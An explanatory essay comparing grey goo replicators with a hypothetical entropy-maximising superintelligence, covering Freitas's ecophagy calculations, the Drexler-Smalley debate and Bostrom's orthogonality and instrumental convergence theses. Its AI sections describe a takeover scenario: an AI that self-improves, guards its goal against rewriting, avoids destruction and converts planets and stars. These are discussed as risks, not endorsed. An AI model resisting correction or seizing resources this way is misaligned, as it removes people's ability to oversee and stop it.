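# Grey goo and entropy-maximising AI: two scenarios for the destruction of a galaxy's resources

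## The two scenarios and the ideas they rest on

Grey goo and the entropy maximiser are hypothetical machines that could use up the matter and energy of a planet, or conceivably of a galaxy. In the grey goo scenario, small self-copying machines with no intelligence turn everything they reach into more of themselves. In the other, a highly intelligent AI sets out to make entropy, loosely the disorder of the physical world, as large as physics allows, and ends up collapsing stars into black holes. Nobody has built either machine or knows how to. Both would cause an enormous value loss, meaning the difference between how good the future could have been and how good it turns out to be.

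### Grey goo

A replicator is any machine or organism that builds copies of itself from materials and energy in its surroundings. Bacteria and crabgrass are replicators. Suppose engineers make one the size of a bacterium but tougher, able to feed on almost any living matter and to run on sunlight. It builds a copy, the two build two more, and the number doubles with every round. Most of the damage comes late, because a population that has consumed half a planet is one doubling away from consuming the rest. Each machine repeats a fixed copying routine, with no plan or further aim. The growth stops only when materials or energy run out, or when something destroys the machines faster than they multiply.

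The American engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom with molecular assemblers, proposed machines that would place reactive molecules with atomic precision. An assembler that could build almost anything could presumably build another assembler, and by Drexler's arithmetic an unchecked population would outweigh the Earth within two days. The book gives grey goo only two paragraphs and a note. Drexler chose the name mainly to show that success in competition is different from worth, rather than to describe colour or texture. Machines that wiped out every living thing would have outcompeted life, but could still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

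Before Drexler, the mathematician John von Neumann had described self-replicating machines of ordinary size, and Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) had depicted a planet ruled by swarms of tiny ones. The magazine *Omni* brought Drexler's phrase to a mass readership in November 1986. Drexler had assumed that somebody designed the machines to survive and copy themselves in the wild, but popular retellings often have them acquire this ability by accident. In 2000 Robert Freitas, who works on medical uses of nanotechnology, published the first quantitative analysis of the scenario, which he called ecophagy, meaning the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators. Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

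All of these versions stay on one planet. To threaten a galaxy, the replicators would have to cross interstellar space. The usual candidate for this is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself at each star system it reaches.

### The entropy maximiser

The second scenario involves an AI that predicts, plans and invents far better than any person, and whose only goal is to maximise physical entropy. Burning a forest would raise entropy slightly, and burning all the nuclear fuel in a star would raise it a good deal more. But black holes hold more entropy than anything else that can be made from the same matter, so a clever enough AI with this goal would bring stars together until they collapsed into black holes. It would bear people no ill will, but it would treat them, their planet and their sun as matter whose entropy could be increased.

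Unlike grey goo, which comes from Drexler, the entropy-maximising AI scenario has no single author. It combines remarks that physicists and forum writers made for other purposes. One part is the goal, which the physicist Tegmark (2014) discussed in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He listed entropy among the few quantities that physics defines well enough for an AI to maximise, but dismissed it as something hardly anyone would want maximised. He did not mention black holes.

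The idea of an AI that throws matter into black holes comes from a political argument. Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants faster technological progress. Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of one of its founders, justified this by a supposed thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations, which find free energy and use it on an ever larger scale. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on an internet forum, takes the physics seriously but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that if high entropy is the measure of success, life is a poor way to get it, because dropping the same matter into a black hole produces vastly more. It adapts a well-known line about indifferent AI: "you are made out of mass which it can throw into a black hole".

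The "it" in that sentence is the universe, which has no plans, whereas the scenario involves an AI with a goal. The Earth would have far more entropy as a black hole than as a planet, but it stays a planet because an enormous energy barrier separates the two states and nothing in nature is pushing it across. An AI trying to maximise entropy would look for a way over such a barrier, which a natural tendency does not do. The scenario therefore depends on intelligence as well as thermodynamics, and an argument that the universe does not favour life cannot by itself show that stars are in danger.

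Discussions of galactic-scale disasters come close to pairing the two scenarios. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post that lists threats to a civilisation spread over many stars, includes both self-replicating machines and artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The author is certain that both are possible and guesses that, once released, the replicators would have a 75% chance of ending such a civilisation and the superintelligence an 80% chance. The superintelligence entry is much broader than the entropy maximiser, since it covers any hostile AI, including one that builds replicators as weapons.

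### Entropy, free energy and black holes

Physicists describe a system at two levels. The large-scale state is what an observer could measure, such as temperature or the positions of some billiard balls. Underneath it lies the exact arrangement of every atom, and a great many arrangements fit the same large-scale state. Entropy is the logarithm of their number. In units of Boltzmann's constant k, which converts between temperature and energy, the definition is

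$$S = \ln W$$

where W is the number of arrangements.

In billiards, for example, a player strikes the cue ball, the balls roll and collide, and after a few seconds everything is at rest. Friction has turned all of their energy into heat, slightly warming the cloth. The energy started in one ball moving in one direction and is now spread over the vibrations of countless atoms, which can share it in far more ways, so W has grown. The player can no longer use that energy to knock a ball into a pocket. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, and it shrinks as entropy rises.

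The forum essay uses the same table to show how one-sided the process is. It relies on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999: seeing the process run backwards is less likely than seeing it run forwards by a factor of

$$e^{-\Delta S}$$

where ΔS is the entropy produced. When the balls have stopped, ΔS is simply the energy of the shot divided by k times the temperature of the table. A ball of 170 grams moving at two metres a second carries about a third of a joule. At room temperature that gives a ΔS of roughly 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the cloth hands its heat back and sends the ball rolling towards the cue is therefore one in a number with more than thirty billion billion digits. And that is one gentle shot.

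Almost anything that happens raises entropy. Trees and car engines do, and grey goo would as a by-product of copying itself. The entropy maximiser differs in how much it would raise entropy and in having that as its goal. The free energy it would use up is finite. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the observable universe supplies more, so whatever one agent degrades is lost to all the others.

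A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape once it crosses the boundary, called the event horizon. Some black holes form when very heavy stars collapse at the end of their lives. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the threshold at about 25 times the mass of the Sun. Physicists assign a black hole an entropy that grows with the square of its mass, so an agent trying to maximise entropy would prefer a few huge black holes to many small ones.

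### Could something so intelligent want something so pointless?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Bostrom calls the thesis "orthogonal" because intelligence and goals are like two axes at right angles, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. The thesis is the standard reply to many people's first objection to the entropy maximiser, which is that a mind able to rearrange stars would surely notice that entropy is not worth pursuing.

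Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, a way of pursuing a goal can be unintelligent, but the goal itself cannot. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans his life with normal care but is completely indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that such a man could still be superb at planning.

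One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind might come to believe certain moral truths, and that perhaps nobody can fully believe them without being moved to act on them. David Hume's theory of motivation rules this out, since he held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be brilliant at planning and never form them. Bostrom also allows that a machine might be built so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires.

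The reply is a good argument about what is possible, but it gives no probability. Bostrom concedes some small exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also says that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to give an AI than a human-like set of values. That is plausible for a machine whose programmers write the goal down, but less obviously true of systems that learn most of what they know from human writing.

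### Why most goals make resources useful

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them. This makes a superintelligent AI partly predictable even though, under orthogonality, it could have any final goal. One shared aim is survival. An AI that places no value on its own survival will still avoid destruction if it expects to do more for its goal by continuing to exist. Another is keeping the same final goal, because an agent that lets others rewrite its goal will stop working for the present one. An agent might still change its goal in some cases, for instance to bind itself to keep its promises so that others will trade with it.

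Tegmark doubts that goals are this stable. People often change their goals as they learn, and an AI told to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven would no longer have a clear goal if it concluded that there are no souls. The objection is strongest against goals defined by concepts that science might later abandon.

The intermediate aim that matters most for the destruction of a galaxy is getting resources. Sandberg and colleagues, whose paper asks why alien civilisations might lie dormant for billions of years, argue that nearly all goals benefit from having more of them. If a civilisation values certain states of the world, such as happiness or knowledge, it can use extra matter and energy to support more happy minds, or to compute and store the results. If it values actions instead, it still needs resources, because any action with a discernible effect changes something physical.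 Goals with a limit can be exceptions, since a civilisation that wants a fixed amount of something can get it at home and stop.

The thesis does not apply to grey goo, which has no goals. Grey goo takes in matter because copying requires it.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of Bostrom's two theses is an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. The AI makes itself more intelligent because greater intelligence would help it get more paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into factories. Many readers concluded that people should be careful what they ask for. Yudkowsky later said that in the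 intended story, people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one anyway, which is why the example was changed from paperclips to meaningless molecular squiggles. An entropy maximiser could arise in either way, from a goal people gave the AI or from one its internal processes settled on.

The paperclip maximiser gathers resources to build something and grey goo gathers them to copy itself, but the entropy maximiser's goal is to use them up. A paperclip maximiser has a lasting use for stars as power plants. *Losing the Future* describes a similar use of stars, in a region ten thousand light years in radius where every star sits inside a shell that harvests its energy and nobody is happy about it. An entropy maximiser would also need power plants, probes and computers, but only while there was other matter left to collapse. After that, it would have no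 reason to preserve its own hardware, which would have more entropy inside a black hole than outside one.

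## How self-replicating machines could consume a planet

Drexler's arithmetic begins with one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, a design that Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint from *Engines of Creation* in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Its working part is a molecular assembler of about a million atoms, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A polymer tape carries the building instructions as a pattern of bumps, a reader turns the bumps into arm movements, and conveyors bring in energy and raw material. With extra arms and a simple computer, the parts total fewer than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounded up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

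Starting from one machine, and with every copy building in its turn, the number after a time t is

$$N = 2^{t/\tau}$$

where τ is the time one copy takes. Ten hours holds 36 copying times, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. To turn numbers into weight, suppose that all billion atoms are carbon. One replicator then weighs 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the sum runs like this:

| Time from the start | Doublings | Number of replicators | Total mass |
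|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kg, more than the Earth |
| 44 hours | 157 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ kg, more than the Sun |

After ten hours, the 68 billion machines would together weigh about as much as a grain of sand. Drexler's estimate that they would consume the Earth in two days is correct, and the Sun would take only about six hours more.

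Drexler added that the bottle would run dry long before any of this. He meant the calculation to show the limits of doubling as well as its speed. His grey goo warning comes in a later chapter and is about competition. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s might crowd out real ones with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". These machines could do such damage without outweighing the Earth, if they were better than living things at getting food and making copies of themselves.

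To consume a planet, self-replicating machines would need to use most living matter as raw material, get enough energy to build with, and copy themselves accurately enough that most copies work. They would also have to outpace any predator or defence, and somebody would have to release them, on purpose or by mistake.

### Food and energy

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put numbers on most of these conditions. He assumed machines built largely of diamond-like carbon, as in Drexler's designs. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.032% of the Earth's crust. Rock is also a very poor fuel, because its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre to do anything useful. Carbon-based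 grey goo would therefore consume a planet's living things but leave its rock intact. Freitas puts the mass of all living things on Earth at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly a billionth of the planet's mass.

Living matter would supply fuel as well as carbon. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of it, with some 100 million joules of recoverable chemical energy, at least ten times what the same area gets from eight hours of bright sunshine. Burning all living matter would use up only 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Energy might still run short, because diamond stores more of it than wood or flesh does. Machines made of diamond would have to burn some of the living matter to get enough energy to convert the rest, and might never turn all the carbon into copies. The biosphere would still be destroyed, because the unused carbon would end up in the air as carbon dioxide.

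Diet is the harder condition to meet, because an omnivorous machine needs chemistry for wood, shell, fat, leaf and bone, and the right elements in the right amounts. Drexler's designs need far more sulphur than living things contain. Freitas calculates that waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though using different materials might ease such shortages. A machine with a narrow diet would be much easier to design, and Freitas thinks such machines pose the highest near-term risk. Asphalt and tyre rubber, for example, are uniform, rich in energy and spread along the world's roads, where vehicles could carry the machines from place to place. The world's road asphalt has about 0.6% of the mass of living things, so replicators that ate only asphalt would wreck transport but would not destroy the biosphere.

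### Copying and release

Neither Drexler's calculation nor Freitas's growth formula allows for bad copies. Suppose one misplaced atom ruins a machine of a billion atoms. If the arm misplaces one atom in a billion, about 37% of the copies work, and each doubling takes a little over two rounds of copying instead of one. If it misplaces one in a hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and a doubling takes six months. Real designs could presumably tolerate or repair some flaws, so the drop would be less steep, but a tenfold loss of accuracy can reduce explosive growth to almost none. Heat also reduces accuracy. According to figures Freitas takes from Drexler, a force sensor ten nanometres across gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% of the time at 500 kelvin (227 °C) and 16% at 1,000 kelvin.

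Drexler had warned of accidental release. Freitas considered an accidental origin highly unlikely, because building a machine that can consume the biosphere would take long, deliberate work. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a fuller version of this argument from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group. Grey goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny machine: moving about, keeping out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals, carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them, breaking down random chemicals into simple ones, and building with the results. A tiny fabricator inside a factory needs only the last of these and stops when unplugged. The Center concluded that there was no risk of making grey goo by accident, but it worried about blackmailers and about hobbyists like those who write computer viruses.

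The argument is too narrow to support the claim of "no risk at all". It applies to a factory that turns into grey goo through a malfunction, but not to the escape of a machine that somebody deliberately built to forage for itself. Freitas had suggested in 2000 that this could happen through experiments that try to create artificial life in hardware, perhaps by letting designs evolve.

### How fast it could spread

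The smallest replicator that Freitas thinks plausible has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copies itself in perhaps 100 seconds. He assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, so the total mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each copying time, instead of the 2 in Drexler's formula. The carbon in living things would be enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. To reach that total, a single machine would have to multiply its mass by 7 × 10³², which would take 76 copying times, or a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it started work, the same growth would take 109 doublings, or three hours.

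Both figures assume that the machines always have material within reach, but on a globe they would use up what was nearby and the infestation would have to spread. Machines smaller than a bacterium travel at about the speed of the wind, which Freitas takes to be 10 metres a second. An infestation that escaped from a single laboratory would therefore need about 30 days to get round the world, however fast the machines copied. Only the machines at its edge would go on copying, because those behind would have nothing left to consume, so growth would be much slower than exponential. Consuming the planet within hours would require scattering the machines beforehand. The travelling time falls to six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced release sites, and to 40 minutes with a million.

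### The heat limit

Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Building a copy gives off heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. Freitas looks at the last doubling, in which the machines go through half of the biosphere at once. If that doubling releases an energy E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the average temperature above T is

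$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 e\sigma T^4 - P_{\text{sun}}}$$

Here R is the Earth's radius, e (not the 2.72 in the growth formula) measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to radiated power, and P_sun is the power the Earth already absorbs from sunlight. The denominator is the planet's spare capacity to radiate heat.

E depends on how wasteful the machines are. Drexler estimated about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product with ordinary methods, and 0.1 in theory with chemistry so gentle that it is almost reversible. Freitas works out the minimum time for a range of values, converted here into everyday units:

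| Average surface temperature | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (water boils) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Machines made of diamond or sapphire might survive well above the boiling point of water, but the organic matter they consume would not. Sugar turns to caramel at 433 kelvin and wood can catch fire at about 500, so the heat from replicating too quickly would burn the material the machines need.

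In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves in 100 seconds, release 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram and keep the planet at or below 300 kelvin. The first 95 or so doublings take less than three hours. By then the machines weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, only 0.001% of all living matter, but they give off as much heat as the Earth can shed at that temperature. Each later doubling has to take twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines must stay within the same heat limit. The last 17 doublings take about seven months.

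The machines would be sitting on leaves and soil under a thin, insulating layer of still air, so the heat would go mostly into themselves and their food. Freitas calculates that if all of it stayed there, they would warm by about 5,000 degrees. The oceans could in principle absorb the same heat and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

### Speed against stealth

Fast replicators would therefore be easy to detect. Freitas assumes that climatologists would notice at once if warming reached 4 °C. The paper's best-known result is that machines which stay below this threshold need about 20 months to finish. The threshold seems high, since climatologists can measure changes of a tenth of a degree in the global average, and satellites could detect an infestation's hot spots much earlier.

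If the replicators worked more slowly, the biosphere would grow back while they consumed it. Dead plants no longer absorb carbon dioxide, so the gas builds up and the surviving plants may grow faster. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year to outpace this regrowth. Slower replicators might never finish, and in all those years people could detect them by examining soil samples under a microscope.

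The cryptographer Hal Finney criticised the 20-month figure within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that it applies only if the machines are supposed to eat the whole biosphere without anyone noticing, which is absurd because people would notice the loss of New York long before they could measure a change in temperature. He also thought the machines too wasteful. Plants lose about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules assumed nanotechnology less efficient than a plant. At 10 megajoules, the seven months in the example shrink to about three weeks. Freitas used the higher figure because early designs would be crude, especially in the chemistry of an omnivore. His result therefore covers only early designs, but the conclusion in his abstract covers every scenario he examined.

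Finney added that with Drexler's ideal chemistry the whole process might take as little as 76 seconds. That number comes from a different calculation, in which Freitas ignored heat and assumed a copying time of one second, which he called probably unachievable. Even with the ideal chemistry, the last doubling would have to take at least about 17 minutes to avoid generating enough heat to boil the water.

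The paper's own figures also conflict. The 20-month estimate assumes that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas says elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. Solar power could not make up the difference, because the formula already counts sunlight as heat. The excess seems to arise because he assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, whereas Drexler's estimate was for each kilogram of finished product, and the carbon supply limits the product to 23% of the matter consumed. Counting only the machines built in the last doubling reduces the heat to about 6 × 10²² joules and the time from 20 months to about ten weeks.

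The heat limit still applies to every replicator, and it rules out the two-hour scenario for any machine as inefficient as a plant. How much warning it would give is far less certain. Estimates range from minutes to more than a year, depending almost entirely on the replicators' efficiency, which nobody can yet measure.

### Machines that feed on air, sea or rock

Replicators could also grow on something other than living matter and turn on the biosphere later, or simply smother it. Freitas examined three versions.

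"Grey plankton" would live on the seabed, where methane deposits hold 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of carbon, roughly ten times as much as all living things. Carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater holds still more. The machines would multiply out of sight and then come ashore in enormous numbers. Their heat would also make them detectable here. Freitas calculates that once the machines weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, having used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them, they would cause a warming of one degree near the sea floor, which instruments could already detect in 2000. Detecting them this early would require thermometers all over the ocean floor.

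"Grey lichen" would build itself from the silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen in ordinary rock. Because rock offers little energy, the lichen would run on sunlight, which would make it grow slowly. Even if it were spread perfectly over all the land on Earth, it would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things, and would by then have converted the top centimetre of the continents.

"Grey dust" is the worst of these scenarios. The machines would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, and they would kill by blocking the Sun. Smaller machines copy themselves faster, but ultraviolet light destroys very small ones. Freitas finds that the best compromise is a machine with a radius of 275 nanometres, made up mostly of a graphite sunshade, which copies itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time that winds need to spread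 the copies, the dust would dim the Sun by 1% after 1.85 days and black it out after 2.0. That leaves about three and a half hours between the first clear sign and darkness. The machines would then shade one another and growth would level off, so they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas says it would be very difficult to build such a machine almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but the scenario still fits poorly with his conclusion that every scenario leaves time to respond.

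### Defences

Freitas proposes straining the dust out of the air with a net. A million sites around the world, about one for every town, would each launch 88 kilograms of small flying robots that cannot copy themselves. The robots would stretch a mesh of carbon threads over the whole Earth and sink slowly through the atmosphere, collecting the dust. One pass takes about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the net finished. Freitas answers that the dust stops growing exponentially once it shades itself, which lets the robots catch up, and that a much thicker mesh could filter the air in about 15 minutes.

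More generally, he works out how many defenders it takes to hold a growing population steady. If a defender needs a time t_destroy to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs a time τ to copy itself, the defenders must have a mass of at least

$$M_{\text{defenders}} \ge \frac{t_{\text{destroy}}}{\tau}\, M_{\text{replicators}}$$

If a defender takes ten seconds to destroy a replicator, and a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one kilogram of defenders can hold a hundred kilograms of replicators in check. Freitas expects the ratio of destruction time to copying time to be small, because breaking a complicated machine is usually easier than building one, and because defenders can be made in advance and need not spend effort on copying or hiding. But t_destroy includes the time spent finding the target, which could be nearly all of the total when the target is a bacterium-sized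 machine in a forest.

Freitas therefore adds surveillance by about 10²¹ microscopic robots, which would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Packed together, they would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres, and they would draw 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. Surveillance is most needed against an attacker who wants to kill rather than convert biomass. Such an attacker would let the machines multiply undetected and then switch them all to destruction. Freitas estimates that about 42 grams of these machines inside a human body could kill within a second, while one milligram would take about 60 years.

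Finney objected that Freitas pits one of the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, a system that inspects every cell on the planet, against replicators less efficient than grass. Cruder machines might destroy the world before anyone could build such a system. Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose essay in *Wired* had made these fears famous that spring, told Freitas that any such shield looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. Freitas replied in 2006 that a ban on the research would fail, and would mostly hold back the people working on defences.

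His nearer-term proposals are less vulnerable to Finney's objection. Two of them need no nanotechnology: an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators in hardware, and infrared satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted a long research programme on countermeasures.

### Why bacteria have not done it

The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, about as fast as Drexler's replicator copies itself. By his formula, the descendants of one bacterium could outweigh the Earth in two days. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years, and Freitas estimates that there are about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, perhaps half of all living matter, yet none of their many species has taken over the planet.

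The most obvious limit on self-replicating machines is their supply of raw material. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* dismisses grey goo on the grounds that assemblers, like bacteria, could not travel far unless something carried them and would run out of material. The travel argument is weak, since wind and water have carried bacteria to almost every habitat on Earth. The raw material argument holds for bacteria, which divide at full speed only in brief periods of plenty. Whether it holds for grey goo depends on which materials the machines could use. If they could use almost anything, they would run out only after consuming nearly everything.

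The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suspects a basic trade-off between how many kinds of food a replicator can digest and how fast it can copy itself. The fastest bacteria digest only a few kinds of food, within narrow limits of temperature and acidity. Szabo argues that no bacterium is really self-sufficient, because each relies on the organisms around it for ready-made ingredients. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. There is a mechanical reason to expect a trade-off, since a machine that digests more kinds of food has more equipment to copy. Freitas's two-hour estimate assumes a single tiny machine with both a universal diet and a copying time of 100 seconds, about a tenth of what the fastest bacteria need. However, Szabo's evidence is thin, and a larger machine with more arms might keep its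 copying time down.

Other limits on bacterial growth might not apply to machines. Viruses and single-celled predators kill bacteria in huge numbers, and they attack a strain more heavily as it becomes common. Nothing alive can digest diamond, so grey goo built from it would start with no natural enemies. Bacteria also evolve as they spread, splitting into specialists that compete with one another and eat one another's waste. Replicators that copied themselves exactly would not do this, but if copying errors let them evolve, they might form an ecosystem of their own.

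In three billion years, evolution has not produced an organism that consumes the planet. That is a lot of evidence, but only about designs that evolution was able to try. Evolution works by small changes to organisms that already function, and it has never produced one that builds its body out of diamond. Its record is a good reason to doubt that anyone could make grey goo by modifying ordinary biochemistry, but much weaker evidence against Drexler's machines, if they are possible at all.

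## Whether self-replicating nanomachines could be built

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, made the best-known case against Drexler's machines. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had started his journey into nanotechnology. In 1996 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 he wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that robots of the kind Drexler imagined would "never" appear.

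### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that a robot arm pushing in a new atom would also disturb its neighbours, because the electrons that hold an atom in place respond to the exact position of every atom nearby. To be sure of the result, the machine would have to control the neighbours too, which Smalley supposed would take an extra arm for each of them. But the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, only a few atoms wide, and the arms' fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom also bonds to the fingers carrying it, and may not come off in the right place. Finney (2001), who posted excerpts from the magazine to a mailing list, saw little in them that was new to people who knew Smalley's views.

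Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed with three more letters between the two men. He objected that none of his designs had fingers that grip single atoms. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece. The atoms within the molecule are already bonded to one another, so nothing else has to hold them. To avoid the problem of stickiness, designers would choose molecules that bind more tightly to the workpiece than to the tool. Drexler pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

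Smalley accepted this and changed his objection. He asked where an assembler that worked like an enzyme would get its enzymes, and how it would detect damaged ones. Enzymes work in water, and living things have never used them to make silicon crystals, steel or copper. A self-copying machine that relied on water would therefore be a kind of living thing, with the same weaknesses and a limited range of materials, while one that worked without water would need a branch of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

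Drexler answered that he had meant something closer to a factory, with conveyors to bring molecules together and computers to control them. Molecules that never touch cannot react, so controlling where they meet should prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected such equipment to carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer chip switches. Small machines can work this fast because their parts travel short distances. An arm a metre long that moves at a metre a second makes about one stroke a second, while an arm a millionth of that length makes a million at the same speed. For comparison, a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein.

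In the last letter, Smalley wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that getting the right one takes a large group of other atoms arranged around the two molecules to guide them, which is more or less an enzyme. Drexler had said that engineers could always pick a different reaction when one failed, but Smalley thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

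The finger argument fails against the designs Drexler published. The argument about water is also overstated. In the 1980s the chemist Alexander Klibanov and others showed that many enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, and manufacturers grow diamond films from hot gas. Drexler wrote to the same magazine in June 2004 that he knew of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would defend the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces the letter.

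A better objection is that the list of dependable reactions is short. A machine that copies itself needs one for every kind of joint in its own body. Drexler had calculations for these reactions, but Smalley wanted experiments. In at least one experiment, in 2003, a group at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. Some reactions of this kind therefore work, but nobody knows if there are enough of them to build a replicator. Accuracy is less of a worry than Smalley suggested. A billion-atom replicator would need roughly the same accuracy as bacteria, which copy their DNA with about one mistake in a billion letters because enzymes check and repair the copy.

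Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report for the British government. They found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest in making them among mainstream scientists or companies. This is a much weaker claim than Smalley's "never", since a field that interests few scientists will not produce much evidence either way. The academies wanted regulators to concentrate on the toxicity of nanoparticles, which factories were already making. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council examined the calculations behind the idea. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that such manufacturing would reach, and it recommended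 funding experiments to test the theory.

### Factories that cannot run away

By the time of the debate, Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing required anything like a free-living replicator. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained why in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Drexler's book had encouraged readers to picture the machines as bacteria, which multiply by repeated doubling. Phoenix and Drexler argue that a factory can also keep doubling its productive capacity, by using its equipment to make more of the same equipment.

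If a desktop factory could build another in a day, and each copy did the same, there could be about a billion of them after 30 days. But each would work only while somebody supplied it with purified chemicals, electricity and instructions, so the growth would stop when the supplies did. People have used machine tools to make other machine tools for two centuries without the tools ever replicating out of control.

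Such a factory does not need to move about, live off natural materials or mutate in small steps. Bacteria adapt to new surroundings through small genetic changes, most of which they survive and a few of which help them. Engineers can instead write a factory's instructions so that a corrupted copy fails to run. An accident would have to add the abilities that the Center had listed as requirements for grey goo. Engineers would have a commercial reason to leave these out, because a machine that carries its own digestive system and navigation has less room for the equipment that makes the product.

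None of this stops somebody from building a foraging replicator on purpose. Drexler said in 2004 that runaway replicators broke no law of physics, although nobody could build one with the tools of the time. Phoenix and Drexler expected that building one would be very difficult and that few people would want to. They proposed a ban on building them, but worried more about ordinary weapons made in molecular factories, which would be easier to design and would attract far more money. Their view seems right for armies, which want weapons they can aim, but it is less reassuring about a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

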